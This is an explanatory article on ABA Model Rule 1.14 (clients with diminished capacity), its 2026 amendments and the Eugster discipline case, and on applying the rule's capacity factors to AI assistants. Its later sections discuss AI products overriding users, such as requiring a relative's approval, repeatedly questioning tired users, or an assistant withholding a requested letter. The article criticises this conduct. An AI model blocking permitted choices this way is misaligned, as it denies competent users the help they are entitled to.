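# ABA Model Rule 1.14 (Clients with Diminished Capacity) as a Template for Protective Action by AI Assistants

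## What the rule says and how it changed in 2026

Model Rule 1.14 of the American Bar Association (ABA), the national association of US lawyers, is a legal ethics rule about clients who have serious difficulty making decisions. Such a client may be a man with dementia whose children want control of his money, a defendant in a psychotic episode, or a nine-year-old child. A lawyer ordinarily pursues the goals the client sets and keeps the client's confidences. Rule 1.14 applies when doing only that could leave the client exposed to serious harm the client cannot deal with alone. The lawyer must still treat the person as a client as far as possible, but under stated conditions may also take protective action, which means acting to protect the person without their instruction or consent.

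Companies that run AI assistants face a similar problem. Some users are children, and others are in a suicidal crisis, manic, drunk or being swindled. Simply following their instructions may help them come to harm, but overriding everyone who sounds distressed would treat many competent adults as unable to decide for themselves. Lawyers have had a written rule for this problem for decades, and the ABA rewrote it in February 2026, largely because of mistakes lawyers had made under it.

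### How a model rule comes to bind a lawyer

The Model Rules of Professional Conduct are recommendations. The ABA's policy-making assembly, the House of Delegates, votes on them, but the ABA does not license lawyers and cannot punish them. The states do, usually through their highest courts, and a Model Rule binds a lawyer only in the form the lawyer's own state has adopted. Before issuing *ADM File No. 2023-38* (2025), an order amending other conduct rules, the Michigan Supreme Court followed the typical process of giving notice, taking written comments and holding a public hearing. In Virginia, the state bar's council votes first and sends the changes it approves to the state's Supreme Court.

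According to the ACTEC Foundation's *Professional Responsibility Rules When Dealing With Clients Who Have Diminished Capacity*, every state except California had adopted the older Rule 1.14, but their versions differ. The Florida Bar's *R. Regul. Fl. Bar 4-1.14* requires a lawyer to make reasonable efforts to exhaust every other remedy before seeking a guardian. Virginia calls its rule "Client with Impairment" and left out three of the ABA's Comments, the numbered paragraphs of official guidance printed under each rule.

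Enforcement begins with a complaint. In Colorado, a person must request an investigation within five years of when they discovered the misconduct or should have, according to the Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel's *OARC Update* (2026). In Virginia, a district committee can impose nothing harsher than a public reprimand, and only a higher board can suspend a lawyer, according to the Virginia State Bar's *Supreme Court of Virginia Approves Amendments to Part 6, Section IV* (2025). Clients can also sue, and a lawyer can get into trouble for protecting a client too much as well as too little. Tracy Kepler, a former director of the ABA's Center for Professional Responsibility, warns in *Autonomy, Accommodation, and Avoidable Liability*, an August 2026 bulletin from the insurer CNA, that lawyers who rush to guardianship may face claims that they ignored instructions, disclosed confidences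 or acted without authority.

### The old text and the new

Most states still use the older wording, which the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-501.14. Client with diminished capacity* prints in full. Both the older and newer texts have three paragraphs, covering the same three subjects. Some terms need explaining first. A guardian is someone a court gives power over another person's decisions, and a conservator often has the same power over money alone. A guardian ad litem argues in court for a person's best interests, which may differ from that person's wishes. Rule 1.6 is the general rule on confidentiality.

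| Paragraph | Before February 2026 | Adopted 9 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Relationship | Applies when youth, mental impairment or something else has "diminished" a client's capacity for adequately considered decisions. The lawyer must keep up a "normal" relationship as far as reasonably possible. | The lawyer must keep up an "ordinary" relationship as far as reasonably possible, even with a client who has trouble giving direction or making "reasoned, informed choices". Decision-making limitations are substantial difficulty in understanding or evaluating information, or in making or communicating decisions, that remains even with suitable help. |
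| (b) Protective action | The lawyer may act on a reasonable belief that the client has diminished capacity, risks substantial harm and "cannot adequately act in the client's own interest". Examples: consulting people who can protect the client and, "in appropriate cases", seeking a guardian ad litem, conservator or guardian. | The same permission and the same three conditions, now numbered. The client must be unable to act "to address the risk", and the lawyer's action must address that risk. No examples. |
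| (c) Confidentiality | Rule 1.6 applies. A lawyer taking protective action is "impliedly authorized" to reveal information about the client, as far as reasonably necessary to protect the client's interests. | Rule 1.6 applies. A lawyer taking protective action "may reveal" information related to the representation, as far as the lawyer "reasonably believes necessary" for the same purpose. |

The definition in paragraph (a) is new, as the ABA had never defined diminished capacity. It contains no list of causes and no diagnosis, and a client's difficulty counts only if it persists with help. A client who gets lost in a dense letter but follows a plain explanation does not, on that evidence, have decision-making limitations.

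The words "to address the risk," added to paragraph (b), tie the judgment of a client's capacity to the particular danger she faces. For example, a widow may no longer be able to manage her investments but still know how to keep a violent nephew out of the house. A lawyer could have read the older condition as a general judgment of her capacity, and found that she met it because she cannot act in her own interest in some matters. Under the new wording, the lawyer has to ask whether she can deal with the nephew. Since she can, the lawyer may not step in to protect her from him.

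The drafts discussed in 2025 commentary had four paragraphs, with the definition in paragraph (b) and protective action in (c). The adopted text puts the definition in (a). Kepler writes that paragraph (b) now explicitly directs lawyers to explore less restrictive alternatives first, but that paragraph contains no such direction. The preference for the least restrictive action is in Comment 15, which guides interpretation of the rule but lacks the force of its text.

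### Why the ABA rewrote it

The main complaint was that the rule's language appeared to have encouraged and normalized guardianship and conservatorship where gentler measures would have been enough, as the working group that drafted the change wrote in the American Bar Association's *Seeking Comment on Second Discussion Draft of Possible Amendments* (2025). Nicole Shannon, a lawyer at the Michigan Elder Justice Initiative, writes in the State Bar of Michigan's *Proposed Amendments to Michigan Rule of Professional Conduct 1.14 and Its Comments* that some lawyers took these court actions for the preferred response because the rule named them expressly. The older ABA text gave only two examples of protective action, and one of them was the most drastic measure available. The ABA removed both examples from the rule's text and discussed the options in the Comments instead, with warnings attached.

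The working group's memo and Shannon's report give no count of guardianships that lawyers sought because of the older rule's wording, so the case rests on what practitioners have seen. Many of those practitioners wanted the change, but their accounts agree. Bloomberg Law's *ABA, State Bars Urging Attorneys to Pivot From Guardianships* (2026) quotes Anthony Palmieri, a former president of the National Guardianship Association, describing lawyers as a "pipeline" into a system that often lets bad actors victimize vulnerable people. In the Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Nina Kohn Leads Efforts to Reform Model Rule of Professional Conduct*, Kohn, a law professor who helped draft the new text, says that the older rule encouraged some lawyers to make bad decisions, while lawyers who did right by their clients had to answer questions about their conduct and some were threatened with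 discipline.

*Maryland's Major Rethinking of Model Rule 1.14* (Sabatino, 2023) gives an example in which the older rule did not clearly settle whether a lawyer had behaved well or disgracefully. A court appoints a lawyer for a Mr. Jones, whose son has asked it to appoint a guardian for him. In interviews the lawyer learns that Mr. Jones has twice sent large sums to a romance swindler, which neither the son nor the court knows. Now convinced that Mr. Jones does need a guardian, the lawyer tells the son and calls this protective action. Comment 12 now states that in litigation over a client's capacity, the lawyer should argue for the position the client has expressed. If Mr. Jones opposes the guardianship, his lawyer cannot quietly supply evidence to the other side.

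The rule's terminology was another reason for the change. Shannon argues that "diminished" suggests a decline from a fixed baseline, although ability varies with the decision and over time. Shannon also argues that calling the relationship with some clients "normal" implies that the relationship with the rest is abnormal. The ABA also wanted to clear up confusion about clients who already have a guardian. Under the older Comments, lawyers were to look to the guardian for decisions, which did little to help a client who wanted a lawyer to contest the guardianship. Under the new Comment 7, a lawyer may take that client's case and must then follow the client's direction.

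Bernabe (2026) argues in *ABA approves amendments to Model Rule 1.14*, a post on a legal-ethics blog, that under the rewritten rule "the analysis remains essentially the same as in the old rule". He doubts that the word "diminished" was ever a problem, since it meant only that capacity comes in degrees and that the client has less than full capacity. In his view, the new Comments mostly spell out what the older ones implied. He also found the drafting sloppy, noting that a week after the vote, the version on the ABA's website had two paragraphs numbered 4 and several with no number.

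Bernabe is right about the structure of the rule. It still permits a lawyer to act when the client has trouble making decisions, is at risk of serious harm and cannot deal with that risk. Cases and ethics opinions from before 2026 therefore remain good evidence of how these conditions work and where lawyers make mistakes. But "essentially the same" understates two changes. The new definition puts helping the client decide before judging the client's capacity, and paragraph (b) no longer lists guardianship as a remedy.

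The difference would be even larger in Michigan, whose current rule is further from the new text than the ABA's older version was. Michigan allows a lawyer to seek a guardian whenever the client "cannot adequately act in the client's own interest", even if the client faces no threat of harm. A comment to the rule adds that a lawyer for a disabled person who has no legal representative often has to act as de facto guardian.

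### From Maryland to the ABA, and out to the states

The reform began in Maryland. After a three-year process, the state's Supreme Court unanimously adopted a revised rule on 23 March 2023, effective 1 July, and one stated aim was to stop practitioners from misusing the rule against their own clients' legal rights, according to the Maryland State Bar Association's *Maryland Rules Changes on Serving Clients with Diminished Capacity*. The court removed guardianship from the paragraph on protective action and tied that action to the risks at hand. The amended *Md. R. Att'y 19-301.14* (2016) still contains the phrases "diminished capacity" and "impliedly authorized", both of which the ABA later dropped.

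Two Maryland lawyers told Bloomberg Law they thought the change had helped. Barrett King, whose workload is about three quarters guardianship cases, said that judges and other lawyers could now see his job described in writing. These two accounts don't show whether Maryland's courts appoint fewer guardians than before.

Eight ABA bodies, partly inspired by Maryland, asked for a review of the national model. The working group published drafts on 1 April and 21 July 2025, and settled the final text in September after another round of comments. Disability advocates contributed to the drafting. The Center for Public Representation's *ABA Adopts Groundbreaking Amendments to Model Rule 1.14* (2026) records that one of the Center's lawyers joined the work in 2024. The House of Delegates unanimously adopted the new rule as Resolution 100 on 9 February 2026. The stated purpose, according to the American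 Bar Association's *Daily Journal* (2026), was to bring the rule into line with changes in science, law and legal practice.

The states have moved more slowly. Michigan has gone furthest. The State Bar of Michigan's *Summary of Proceedings* (2026) records that the bar's Representative Assembly approved the ABA's language on 25 April 2026, by a voice vote with two abstentions. The Michigan Supreme Court must decide whether to adopt it, and has issued no known order as of December 2026. Bloomberg Law reported in June that Virginia's bar was taking comments, that a District of Columbia subcommittee had the matter for study and drafting, and that Florida's bar would send the text to its committees. Illinois was probably reviewing it, and bar officials in Washington and Utah were watching. New Jersey's top court amended its conduct rules in 2026 but did not change this one. No state is known to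 have put the ABA's 2026 text into force by December 2026, and Maryland still has its own 2023 version.

For now, the new rule expresses the profession's considered view of what is right, but nearly every American lawyer is still bound by an older rule. Palmieri called the new one "more aspirational than operational", though it could be a large step if states adopt it. Rick Black, who runs a nonprofit that presses for openness in guardianship cases, doubts that ethics rules can do much about predatory lawyers in a business that is "increasingly profitable" for them. His objection applies to some extent to any written code, since a rule about good judgment does little to restrain a person who is not trying to exercise it.

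### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism is interference with people for their own good. Soft paternalism overrides choices that are not adequately informed or voluntary, while hard paternalism overrides adequately informed and voluntary ones. The standard example of soft paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto a bridge he does not know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a bystander may seize him without really infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. Holding the man back would be hard paternalism if he knew the bridge was unsafe and had decided to cross anyway.

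The conditions in Rule 1.14 confine protective action almost entirely to the soft kind. They are joined by "and", so danger alone is never enough. Suppose a client decides to sell her house at half its value to pay for a voyage around the world, and she understands the price, the alternatives and what she will live on afterwards. She may suffer substantial financial harm, but she has no decision-making limitations, so paragraph (b) does not permit her lawyer to take protective action. The lawyer owes her candid advice and may tell her the plan is foolish, but must then accept that the objective is hers to choose.

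The rule only partly matches soft paternalism. A client can be lucid and still give in to a relative's threats. Her choice is not voluntary, so a soft paternalist might step in, but paragraph (b) does not cover her because she has no decision-making limitations. The Comments deal with this kind of pressure in other ways, such as a private conversation with the client.

A more worrying gap is that a lawyer who dislikes a client's choice may be tempted to treat the choice itself as proof that she cannot make one. "Substantial difficulty" with a decision is less than inability, and the lawyer judges whether the client can "adequately" act in her own interest. The New York State Bar Association's *Memo from COSAC to ABA Re Possible Amendments to Rule 1.14* (2025) records a version of this worry, which a member of a New York bar committee raised during the drafting. The member wanted to strike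 "reasoned" from the phrase about "reasoned, informed choices", arguing that people without limitations are free to make unreasoned decisions and that a lawyer should not hold clients with limitations to a higher standard.

The ABA kept the word, but it made another change in line with the committee member's view. The older Comments listed the substantive fairness of the client's decision among the factors for judging ability, and so did the July 2025 draft. The final Comment 13 refers instead to the client's *appreciation* of that fairness, so an unfair bargain that the client understands now counts less against her.

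### Carrying the rule over to AI assistants

The user is the person in the conversation and is roughly in the client's position. The assistant is the AI system that answers, and the provider is the company that runs it and decides what the assistant, the company's detection systems and its staff may do. A lawyer in a small office listens to the client, judges the situation and makes any phone calls. With an AI assistant, that work may be split between the assistant, which has access to the conversation, and the provider, which may hold the account details and controls whether a person reviews the case. Any duty drawn from Rule 1.14 must therefore be assigned to either the assistant or the provider.

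Bar associations have written a good deal about lawyers' use of AI tools, for example in the New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, and the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence*. The argument for applying Rule 1.14 to AI assistants themselves is this reference's own.

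What can transfer is a procedure. The rule does not number its steps, but its text and Comments yield six.

1. *Support the person.* Only difficulty that remains after suitable help counts under paragraph (a), so the help has to come first. The Comments suggest plain language, a familiar setting or a trusted helper.
2. *Judge ability.* The lawyer looks at how the client handles the decision at hand and ordinarily does not rely on a diagnosis alone.
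3. *Judge risk.* The threatened harm must be substantial, and the client must be unable to deal with it.
4. *Choose a measure.* It must be reasonably necessary and aimed at that risk. The range in Comment 12 includes a pause for reconsideration, a talk with the family and a call to an adult-protection agency.
5. *Limit disclosure.* Permission to act carries permission to reveal what the action needs, and no more.
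6. *Respect objections.* This step comes from the Comments alone. The lawyer must tell the client about protective action, and in a guardianship case must argue for the client's objectives.

The process can end at the second or third step. If the client can make the decision with help, or if no serious harm threatens, the lawyer returns to the ordinary relationship.

The sequence is shorter in an emergency. A lawyer may take legal action for a person with decision-making limitations whose health, safety or finances face imminent and irreparable harm, even if that person cannot form a client-lawyer relationship. The lawyer must reasonably believe that no other lawyer or representative is available, and may act only to maintain the status quo or avert the harm.

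## Judging whether a person can make the decision, with support

The 2026 definition counts only difficulty that remains "even with appropriate support or accommodations", so a lawyer who has offered a client no help cannot yet know whether the client has decision-making limitations. The new Comments, which the State Bar of Michigan's proposal reproduces, describe what help to try and how to judge any remaining difficulty.

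### Help before judgment

This order shows respect for the client, but it is also practical. When a man with a brain injury can't understand a dense letter, the cause may be his injury or the letter's wording, and the only way to tell is to explain the letter more plainly.

Besides plain language, a familiar setting and trusted helpers, Comment 3 lists communication devices or services and supported decision-making, in which trusted helpers assist a person in understanding and weighing the options but the person still makes the decision. Under Comment 11, a lawyer can also choose a time and place likely to make it easiest for the client to give direction, and can learn techniques from professional associations experienced with clients who have diminished capacity. None of this requires medical training, but it does take time, which many lawyers bill by the hour.

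Comment 2 adds that limitations can vary with the situation, the issue and the day. A woman may know whom she trusts to hold her power of attorney but be unable to follow a tax question about the same estate. Her lawyer should still take her direction on the power of attorney. Even a client who cannot make a particular decision may have preferences and values that can guide the lawyer. An early draft referred to adults with substantial limitations who can make "some decisions". The American Bar Association's working group changed this to "legal decisions" to avoid suggesting that people with disabilities can only ever make some decisions. The Center for Public Representation (2025) had asked for such a change, and had also asked the drafters to require lawyers to consider available supports before taking protective action.

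A helper is the form of support that can most easily take the decision away from the client. A daughter can help her father decide by reminding him what the lawyer said last week, but if she answers for him, she is making the decision. Comment 5 has the lawyer seek the client's informed consent to her presence, look to him rather than her for decisions, and give him a chance to talk alone whenever possible.

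The NYSBA Committee on Standards of Attorney Conduct's *Request for Comment on Second Discussion Draft of Possible Amendments* (2025) argues that difficulty receiving information or communicating a decision is different from difficulty making one, and should not count as diminished capacity. The ABA did not accept this objection to its definition. The committee was right that a man who has lost his speech after a stroke may still know what he wants, but the words "even with appropriate support" already cover most such cases. If he can spell out his wishes on a letter board, he has no limitation under the rule. The clause then applies only to people who cannot communicate a decision by any available means, and whose lawyers therefore cannot take instructions from them, however clearly they think.

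### The five factors

Under Comment 13, the lawyer should "consider and balance" five factors when judging a client's capacity, with no set weights or passing score. A hypothetical client might be an 81-year-old retired bus driver who wants to sign his house over to the neighbor who has cooked for him since his wife died.

The first factor is his ability to articulate the reasoning that led to the decision. He might say that the neighbor has fed him for four years and that his sons are well off and never visit. The lawyer doesn't have to find these reasons persuasive, but does have to see how he got from them to his conclusion. This factor favors fluent people. A client with a speech disorder may have trouble explaining sound reasoning, and the victim of a swindle may repeat a clear explanation that the swindler supplied.

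The second factor is how much the client's state of mind varies and whether he can understand consequences. The lawyer needs to find out whether he knows that the neighbor could sell the house and that he might not get it back. If he knows this on Monday, the lawyer also needs to find out whether he still knows it on Thursday. The lawyer can conclude little from one bad afternoon, and can come back in the morning.

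Third, the lawyer considers whether he appreciates the substantive fairness of the decision. He is giving away most of what he owns in return for meals. If he says that the house is worth far more than the dinners and that he wants her to have it anyway, he understands the imbalance and has accepted it. If he thinks the two are worth about the same, the lawyer has reason to worry.

The fourth factor is whether the decision fits his known long-term commitments and values. If he has said for thirty years that the house would go to his sons, a different decision now needs explaining. He may well have an explanation, such as a falling-out with them, but a lawyer who met him last week doesn't know what he used to say. In a June 2026 question-and-answer column from the law firm Stinson, a lawyer describes a client who has lost confidence in her decisions and now asks what the lawyer would do in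 situations she "would have quickly reasoned through herself". To a stranger she might seem merely cautious. The lawyer has no medical training and doubts being able to assess her, but already supports her by talking her through each situation until she reaches what seems a rational decision.

The last factor is whether supports or accommodations could ease whatever is causing the difficulty. This overlaps with the definition in paragraph (a), so a lawyer applying the rule considers the same question twice. The working group added this factor in July 2025 after comments on its first draft.

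### Reasoned choices and fair ones

Two of these ideas, reasoning and fairness, can lead a lawyer to judge the client's decision rather than the client's ability to make it. The New York committee objected to both.

The proposal to strike "reasoned" from paragraph (a) was based on other clients' freedom to make unreasoned decisions. One member dissented, writing that some developmental disabilities leave a person able to retain information but not to analyze it, so a client might understand every fact about a plea offer and still be unable to work out which option to choose.

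The two sides read the word "reasoned" differently. The dissenting member took it to mean an ability to reason, which some people lack in ways that a test of information alone would miss. Those who argued for striking the word took it to describe the quality of the resulting decision, which is the client's affair. The dissenting member's reading fits the text better, since paragraph (a) refers to the client's "ability" to make reasoned, informed choices. On that reading, a client who can weigh the options but picks one on a whim has no limitation. But the ABA added nothing to prevent the other reading, and a lawyer in a hurry may not notice the difference.

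The committee had the stronger case on fairness. It wanted "substantive fairness" removed from the July 2025 draft because every other factor concerned the client's abilities, values or consistency, and this one alone brought the lawyer's own view of a good bargain into the assessment. The ABA changed the factor to the client's *appreciation* of fairness, which met much of this objection. Some risk remains, because a lawyer who thinks a deal outrageous may doubt that anybody who accepts it has really appreciated how fair or unfair it is.

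### Diagnoses and second opinions

Under Comment 13, a lawyer should ordinarily not rely exclusively on a diagnosis to judge whether a client can make a decision. People diagnosed with dementia include some who cannot follow a conversation and some who still run a household.

If the lawyer knows of a health professional's evaluation of the client's current abilities, the lawyer should take it into account, but the evaluator may have had a different purpose, applied a standard other than the relevant legal one, or seen the client when the client's abilities were different. The Center for Public Representation gives evaluations for public benefits as an example. Someone applying for disability payments has an incentive to show a doctor their worst difficulties, so the resulting report may be a poor guide to whether they can choose a trustee. The Center also cites a case in which an orthopedic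 surgeon was designated to assess someone with intellectual disabilities.

Under Comment 14, a lawyer can form a reasonable belief about a client's limitations without a finding by a court or health professional, and the lawyer's own observations may be enough. The lawyer may also ask a professional for guidance. If asking would reveal confidential information and the client does not or cannot consent, the consultation counts as a protective action and must satisfy paragraph (b). According to the American Bar Association's memo, a lawyer who reveals nothing confidential needs no consent, even where there are no grounds for protective action. A lawyer could therefore ask a geriatrician, without identifying anyone, how early dementia usually affects a person's handling of money.

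A lawyer who is unsure whether a client has diminished capacity might most want to discuss confidential details of the case with a doctor. Without the client's consent, the lawyer may not do so until they reasonably believe that the client has diminished capacity and is in danger. The doctor's advice can confirm or correct that belief, but the lawyer needs the belief before seeking the advice, so they have to begin by talking to the client.

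### Stephen Eugster and Marion Stead

Lawyers sometimes make a quick assessment of a client's mental capacity instead, according to a person interviewed in the ABA Journal's *Model rules changes aim to help avoid ableism*. *In re the Disciplinary Proceeding Against Eugster* (Chambers, 2009), the majority opinion of the Washington State Supreme Court, details how badly this can turn out. The case arose under an older version of the rule.

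In June 2004, Marion Stead hired Stephen Eugster, a lawyer who had practiced for 34 years with no history of discipline. She was 87, recently widowed, and living in an assisted-living home. Her son Roger paid her bills and controlled a trust that her husband had left for her support, and he kept refusing her requests for money. She wanted him out of her affairs. Roger had already questioned her competence when she consulted a different lawyer the year before, and in January 2004 he had a psychologist examine her. The psychologist concluded that she was upset about her husband's illness but had testamentary capacity, the mental ability needed to make a valid will.

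Eugster drafted a new will and trust for her, naming her as trustee and himself as successor trustee. He then met Roger, whom he had once represented in a divorce, and decided that Roger meant well. In August he wrote to Mrs. Stead that she should be proud of her son and think seriously about giving him authority again. This displeased her, but she did not tell Eugster. She went to another lawyer, Andrew Braff, and asked whether Eugster was representing her or Roger.

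On 9 September Braff wrote to Eugster that he now represented Mrs. Stead and that she was revoking Eugster's power of attorney. Four days later Eugster replied that he did not believe she was competent, that she needed a guardian, and that he did not recognize Braff as her lawyer. On 27 September Eugster asked a court to appoint a guardian for her and nominated Roger. In the petition he called her "delusional" for believing that her son was trying to take advantage of her. She received the papers in the common room of the home, which humiliated her.

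Eugster had made no real inquiry into Mrs. Stead's capacity. He knew that she had recently had a mental examination, but the court found no evidence that he had spoken to her doctors or to anyone at the home, and neither he nor Roger had talked to her since 3 August. The court-appointed guardian ad litem interviewed 14 people who had recently dealt with her. All except Eugster and Roger thought her competent, and her doctor agreed. One friend said that she needed help with her finances, because her husband had always handled them, but that she made good decisions and did not need a guardian. Under the 2026 definition, her ability to decide with help would count in her favor. She was also right to suspect that the trust contained more than it should, and Braff recovered three assets that did not belong in it.

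Eugster withdrew his signature from the petition in November, and the court dismissed the case the following February. Mrs. Stead had spent $13,500 defending herself. The bar's hearing officer and its Disciplinary Board both recommended disbarment. The Supreme Court voted 5–4 to suspend him for 18 months instead, and ordered him to repay the money.

The justices disagreed partly about the lawyer's motives. Fairhurst wrote in dissent that the lawyer had filed a petition he knew to be baseless and stood to earn fees if it succeeded. The majority gave more weight to the finding that he had substituted his judgment for his client's, and noted that the bar had never contradicted his claim that he sincerely thought her incompetent. If the majority is right, the case is more troubling, because a well-meaning adviser can make the same mistake without noticing.

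Disagreeing with an adviser, or dismissing one, is not evidence of incapacity. Eugster's reasoning was circular because he had concluded that Roger was trustworthy and then treated Mrs. Stead's continued distrust of Roger as a symptom of incapacity. An adviser who reasons this way will conclude that every client who rejects the advice is incapable of judging it. Chambers noted that Eugster had thought Mrs. Stead competent when she signed the documents he drafted, and seemed to decide she was incompetent on the day he learned she had hired someone else.

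It can still be a reason to ask questions. The majority worried that the case would frighten lawyers who represent the elderly, and said it was regrettably common for a friend or distant relative to gain influence over an impaired person and take them to a new lawyer to rewrite their will. A lawyer who reasonably believes this is happening may act. Eugster argued that later events had proved him right, because Mrs. Stead's estate ended up paying thousands of dollars for management that Roger had provided free, and two days before her death she signed a will in favor of Roger's former wife and an animal shelter. Perhaps these were poor choices, but they are weak evidence of what she could understand in September 2004. Eugster would have learned much more about that by visiting her.

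### The same factors in a chat

The factors can also help in interpreting a conversation with an AI assistant. Imagine that at three in the morning a man asks an assistant to write a letter resigning from the job he has held for eleven years. He also asks how to cash in his retirement account to buy half of a friend's boatyard. He mentions that he has hardly slept since Sunday and has never thought so clearly. This could be the start of a manic episode, or he could just be very excited about the purchase.

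The assistant asks what he will live on for the first year and what happens to his money if the yard fails. In one version, he answers that he has ten months' savings, that he will owe tax on the withdrawal, that he could lose all of it, and that he has wanted to do this since his divorce. In another, he says that money will stop mattering by Friday, then that he is buying three boatyards, then that tax does not apply to him. His first message is the same in both versions, so the assistant needs the two questions to tell them apart.

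| Factor in Comment 13 | What the assistant can observe | What it would need from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Articulating the reasoning | His reasons, and whether they hold together from one message to the next | Whether the friend and the boatyard exist |
| Variability and grasp of consequences | Swings within the chat; his answers about income and tax | How he writes on other days; whether he is drunk or ill |
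| Appreciation of fairness | Whether he can describe what each side gets | The yard's accounts and a realistic price |
| Consistency with long-term values | Only what he reports about them | Memory of earlier chats, or people who know him |
| Effect of support | Whether a plainer explanation changes his answers | Whether someone else is in the room or typing for him |

Almost everything in the middle column is the man's own account of himself. A lawyer meeting him in person would also notice his speech, his clothes and perhaps the smell of drink. The assistant can at least ask him questions to test his understanding. Eugster failed to do this, even though he had far better access to his client.

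Memory of earlier conversations would help most with the fourth factor. If the man discussed boatyards calmly in March, tonight's message looks less like a sudden impulse. The provider decides whether the assistant has such a memory. Memory also carries a risk, because a note from March that he "seemed manic" could bias how the assistant reads everything he writes in June. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems should respond to the vulnerable situation that a conversation reveals, without diagnosing users or classifying them permanently, and that any such assessment should expire when the situation ends. The argument is philosophical, not experimental, but it fits well with Comment 2, under which limitations vary by issue and over time.

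The list of warning signs from Xu and colleagues also shows why a sign should lead to a question rather than a conclusion. It includes requests to confirm a suspicion as a cue that a person's beliefs may be open to distortion. Mrs. Stead's request that a lawyer look into the trust her son controlled would have matched that cue, yet her suspicion was correct. Automated detectors, which make errors of their own, would have the same difficulty with a message like hers.

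An assistant can also repeat Eugster's circular reasoning by treating a person's rejection of its advice as evidence that he can't make the decision. If it suggests sleeping on the decision and the man tells it to stop fussing and write the letter, he has shown only that he disagrees. His answers about income and tax are evidence of his ability to decide.

An assistant can easily provide several of the supports in the Comments. It can put the tax rules into short sentences, take one question at a time, and repeat an explanation as often as he likes. It can ask him to describe in his own words what will happen after he resigns. It can write the letter and suggest that he read it again after some sleep, or ask whether someone he trusts could look at the boatyard's figures with him. These remain supports only while he is free to decline them. An assistant that withholds the letter until morning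 is overriding his choice, and would need the further justification that protective action requires. A helper may also pressure the person being helped. A lawyer can partly solve this problem by asking the daughter to wait outside, but an assistant mostly cannot, because when it asks whether the user is alone, a domineering relative may type the answer.

### When support becomes a burden

Some AI products already offer this kind of help to people with diagnosed impairments. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 45 people aged 60 or over with mild (22), moderate (12) or severe (11) cognitive impairment. They interviewed 31 directly, for 35 to 55 minutes each, and learned about the other 14 from doctors and relatives. The participants used medical question-and-answer assistants, memory-training tools, health apps and companion chatbots.

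The researchers sorted the products' safeguards and aids into five kinds. Some products limited what the AI would tell people, for example by declining to diagnose. Some required a relative or doctor to approve a step. Some cut long conversations short or steered people toward human company. Others displayed warnings and privacy notices. Only the fifth kind directly helped people think, by giving hints and asking questions instead of supplying the answer. One man who had lost his medicine remembered where it was after the system asked whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before.

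For almost all the people with mild impairment, these mechanisms conflicted with their independence. One man could not change the time of a reminder because the app required a second person's face scan. Another, whose system kept prompting him to consult his family about things he felt able to decide, said, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." Requiring a relative's approval like this is not support by the standard of Comment 5, because it moves the decision to the relative.

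Even real support could wear people out. The man with the reminder also complained that the system kept questioning him step by step when he was already tired, until he no longer wanted to use it. Another participant found that the accessibility features had become barriers, because tasks she could once do alone now took many steps and involved other people. Rule 1.14's definition counts only *appropriate* support, and these accounts suggest that the word matters. If an assistant asks a tired person a long series of questions and then treats the muddled answers as proof of inability, it has helped cause the difficulty it is measuring.

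Complaints grew rarer as impairment became more severe, but Meng and colleagues caution that this doesn't necessarily mean the designs worked better for those users. One caregiver said a woman in her care "just does whatever she's told" and showed no sign of finding the system troublesome. The woman may have been content, or may have lost the ability to object. But a man with moderate impairment, speaking for himself, said that the limited information would once have made him angry but was now "just right for me".

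None of the 11 people with severe impairment gave an interview, so the study's findings about them come from what others observed. The study relied on people's memories of using these products, collected at a single point in time, and recruited through health centers and hospitals in particular places. It did not measure whether anyone made better or safer decisions with the AI's help, so it is better evidence of how these safeguards feel to people who can still describe them. The researchers recommend that systems adjust to the person, for instance by guiding someone more directly when they show fatigue and relaxing oversight when they keep showing sound judgment on smaller decisions, but they did not build or test such a system.

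## Judging whether the danger is serious enough to act

A client who cannot make a decision even with help meets only the first of paragraph (b)'s three conditions. The lawyer must also reasonably believe that the client will probably not be able to deal with the danger alone, and that "unless action is taken" the client risks substantial harm, whether to body, finances or something "other". Lawyers usually make these judgments about people they have met. A company with hundreds of millions of users first has to find the few who are in danger, and most of the people its software flags may be safe.

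### Serious harm the client cannot deal with

Neither the rule nor its Comments define "substantial". A loss of $3,000 may be trivial to one client but cause another to lose her apartment, so the lawyer has to consider the client's circumstances. "Other" harm could include deportation or losing custody of a child. The words "unless action is taken" mean that the harm must still be avoidable. If a client wired his savings to a swindler last month and the bank can't recover them, that loss is no reason to alert his family, although the risk that he will send more money might be.

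Suppose a hospital offers $400,000 to a woman injured in a botched operation. She refuses because she wants a jury to hear what happened. Her lawyer thinks she will probably lose at trial and get nothing. She can explain the odds and how she would live without the money, so she has no decision-making limitations, and the lawyer must reject the offer. If instead the operation damaged her memory, and she can't retain the terms of the offer from one meeting to the next, even with written notes and her daughter's help, the same refusal could justify protective action.

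The opposite case is a man with dementia who subscribes to four newspapers he never reads. He can't say what they cost or why he wants them, but his pension easily covers them. His capacity is diminished, but he faces no serious harm, so his lawyer should leave the subscriptions alone. Then a caller posing as his bank persuades him to move $90,000 to a "safe" account. The danger is now substantial, but the lawyer still has to ask whether the client can protect himself. If he arranged last year for his daughter to approve any large transfer, and she has refused this one, he has already protected himself. If he has no such arrangement and can't follow the explanation that the caller is a thief, he meets all three conditions.

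An assistant could separate its users in the same way. An experienced climber who knows how many people have died on a route and wants help planning a solo winter ascent of it should get frank warnings and then the plan. A drunk student who wants a limerick about his roommate is impaired but in no danger. If he mentions that he is about to drive home, the danger is serious and he is too drunk to judge it. If he adds that a friend has taken his keys, the friend has already dealt with the risk.

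This scheme is harder to apply to suicidal users, because a person can describe a wish to die clearly and coherently. Paragraph (b) makes no exception for suicidal clients, so a lawyer needs some evidence of impaired judgment besides the wish itself. If a woman insists that nobody would notice her death, although her sister phones every evening, that is some evidence of impairment, because she can't give weight to a fact she knows. An assistant can respond kindly, ask whether she is safe, or give her a crisis line number without first deciding whether her judgment is impaired, because none of these overrides a decision of hers.

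### Emergencies involving strangers

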